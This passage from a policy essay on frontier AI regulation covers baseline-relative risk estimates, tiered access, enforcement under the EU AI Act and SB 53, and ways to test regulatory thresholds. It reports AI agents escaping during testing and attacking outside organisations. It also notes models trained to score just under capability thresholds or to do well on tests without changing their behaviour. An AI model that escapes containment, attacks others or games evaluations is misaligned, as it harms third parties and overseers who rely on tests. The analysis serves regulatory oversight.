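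A company's estimate of how much risk its model adds also depends on the baseline. Suppose one company's model would raise the yearly chance of a major attack from 1% to 3%, and a rival's similar model would then raise it only to 3.2%. If each company assumes the other will release first, each counts its own contribution as 0.2 percentage points. Both release, and the risk rises by 2.2 points. In the versions that Stelling and colleagues scored, the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks both had clauses that let the company judge its safeguards relative to what competitors do.

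*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that compute and capability thresholds determine what developers must do but not who may obtain a dangerous capability. It proposes tiers of access that reuse the same tests. These tiers account for attackers without requiring an estimate of how many there are. Some frameworks already do this partly. OpenAI's, for example, includes restricting certain abilities to vetted users. But limits on access don't address the risk of an agent misbehaving inside the company that built it.

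### Enforcement up to December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

The first test of these powers concerns agents that escaped during testing. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said that the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies.

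The legal dispute is more about when the rules begin to apply than about which layer they use. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test at all. The Act exempts research, but lawyers dispute how far that exemption extends, as *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code supports that view, because its signatories recognise that they should manage risks throughout development, including before a model goes on the market. However, the Code is voluntary and can't extend the scope of the Act.

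California has the opposite problem. SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, and large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, by default every three months. But its incident reporting depends on an outcome that the Hugging Face attack didn't cause. To learn of such attacks, a regulator would need both California's coverage of internal use and the EU's lower reporting threshold.

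### Evidence that would show which layer works best

Researchers could test rules on past cases by collecting serious incidents and a sample of uneventful deployments, then checking which rules would have raised an alarm in each case and how early. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 deployments led to a serious incident. Suppose also that a compute rule would have sent 720 deployments for review, including all 20, and a capability rule would have sent 216, including 16 of the 20. If a review always prevents the incident, the compute rule prevents four more incidents but requires 504 more reviews, or 126 for each additional incident prevented. At $100,000 per review, the compute rule is better only if the average incident does more than $12.6 million of damage. An outcome rule would raise no false alarms, but its alarms would come too late to prevent the harm.

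A replay can't show how companies would behave once a rule was in force. They might train models to score just below a capability threshold without reducing the capability itself as much. Anthropic's training on test-like dilemmas had a similar effect, improving test results more than behaviour outside the test. Regulators would therefore need to keep some tests secret and check whether models just under the threshold cause more incidents than their scores suggest.

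For risk thresholds, the most useful experiment would be to have several independent teams estimate the risk from the same model in the same scenario. If the limit is $5 million a year and the estimates all fall between $1 million and $3 million, the limit could reasonably be used to decide whether a company may release the model, although agreement wouldn't prove the estimates right. If they range from $500,000 to $50 million, the decision would depend on which team the company hired, and that would be enough to rule out a strict limit.

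Comparing jurisdictions is less promising. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Many of the same companies operate in all three states and in Europe, so a safeguard that one law requires will often protect people elsewhere. From January 2027 California must publish yearly summaries of the incidents developers report, but these may contain very few cases under the present definition of an incident. If developers also had to report near misses, including the model's capabilities, the safeguards in place and the sequence of events, researchers could test every kind of threshold on the same data.
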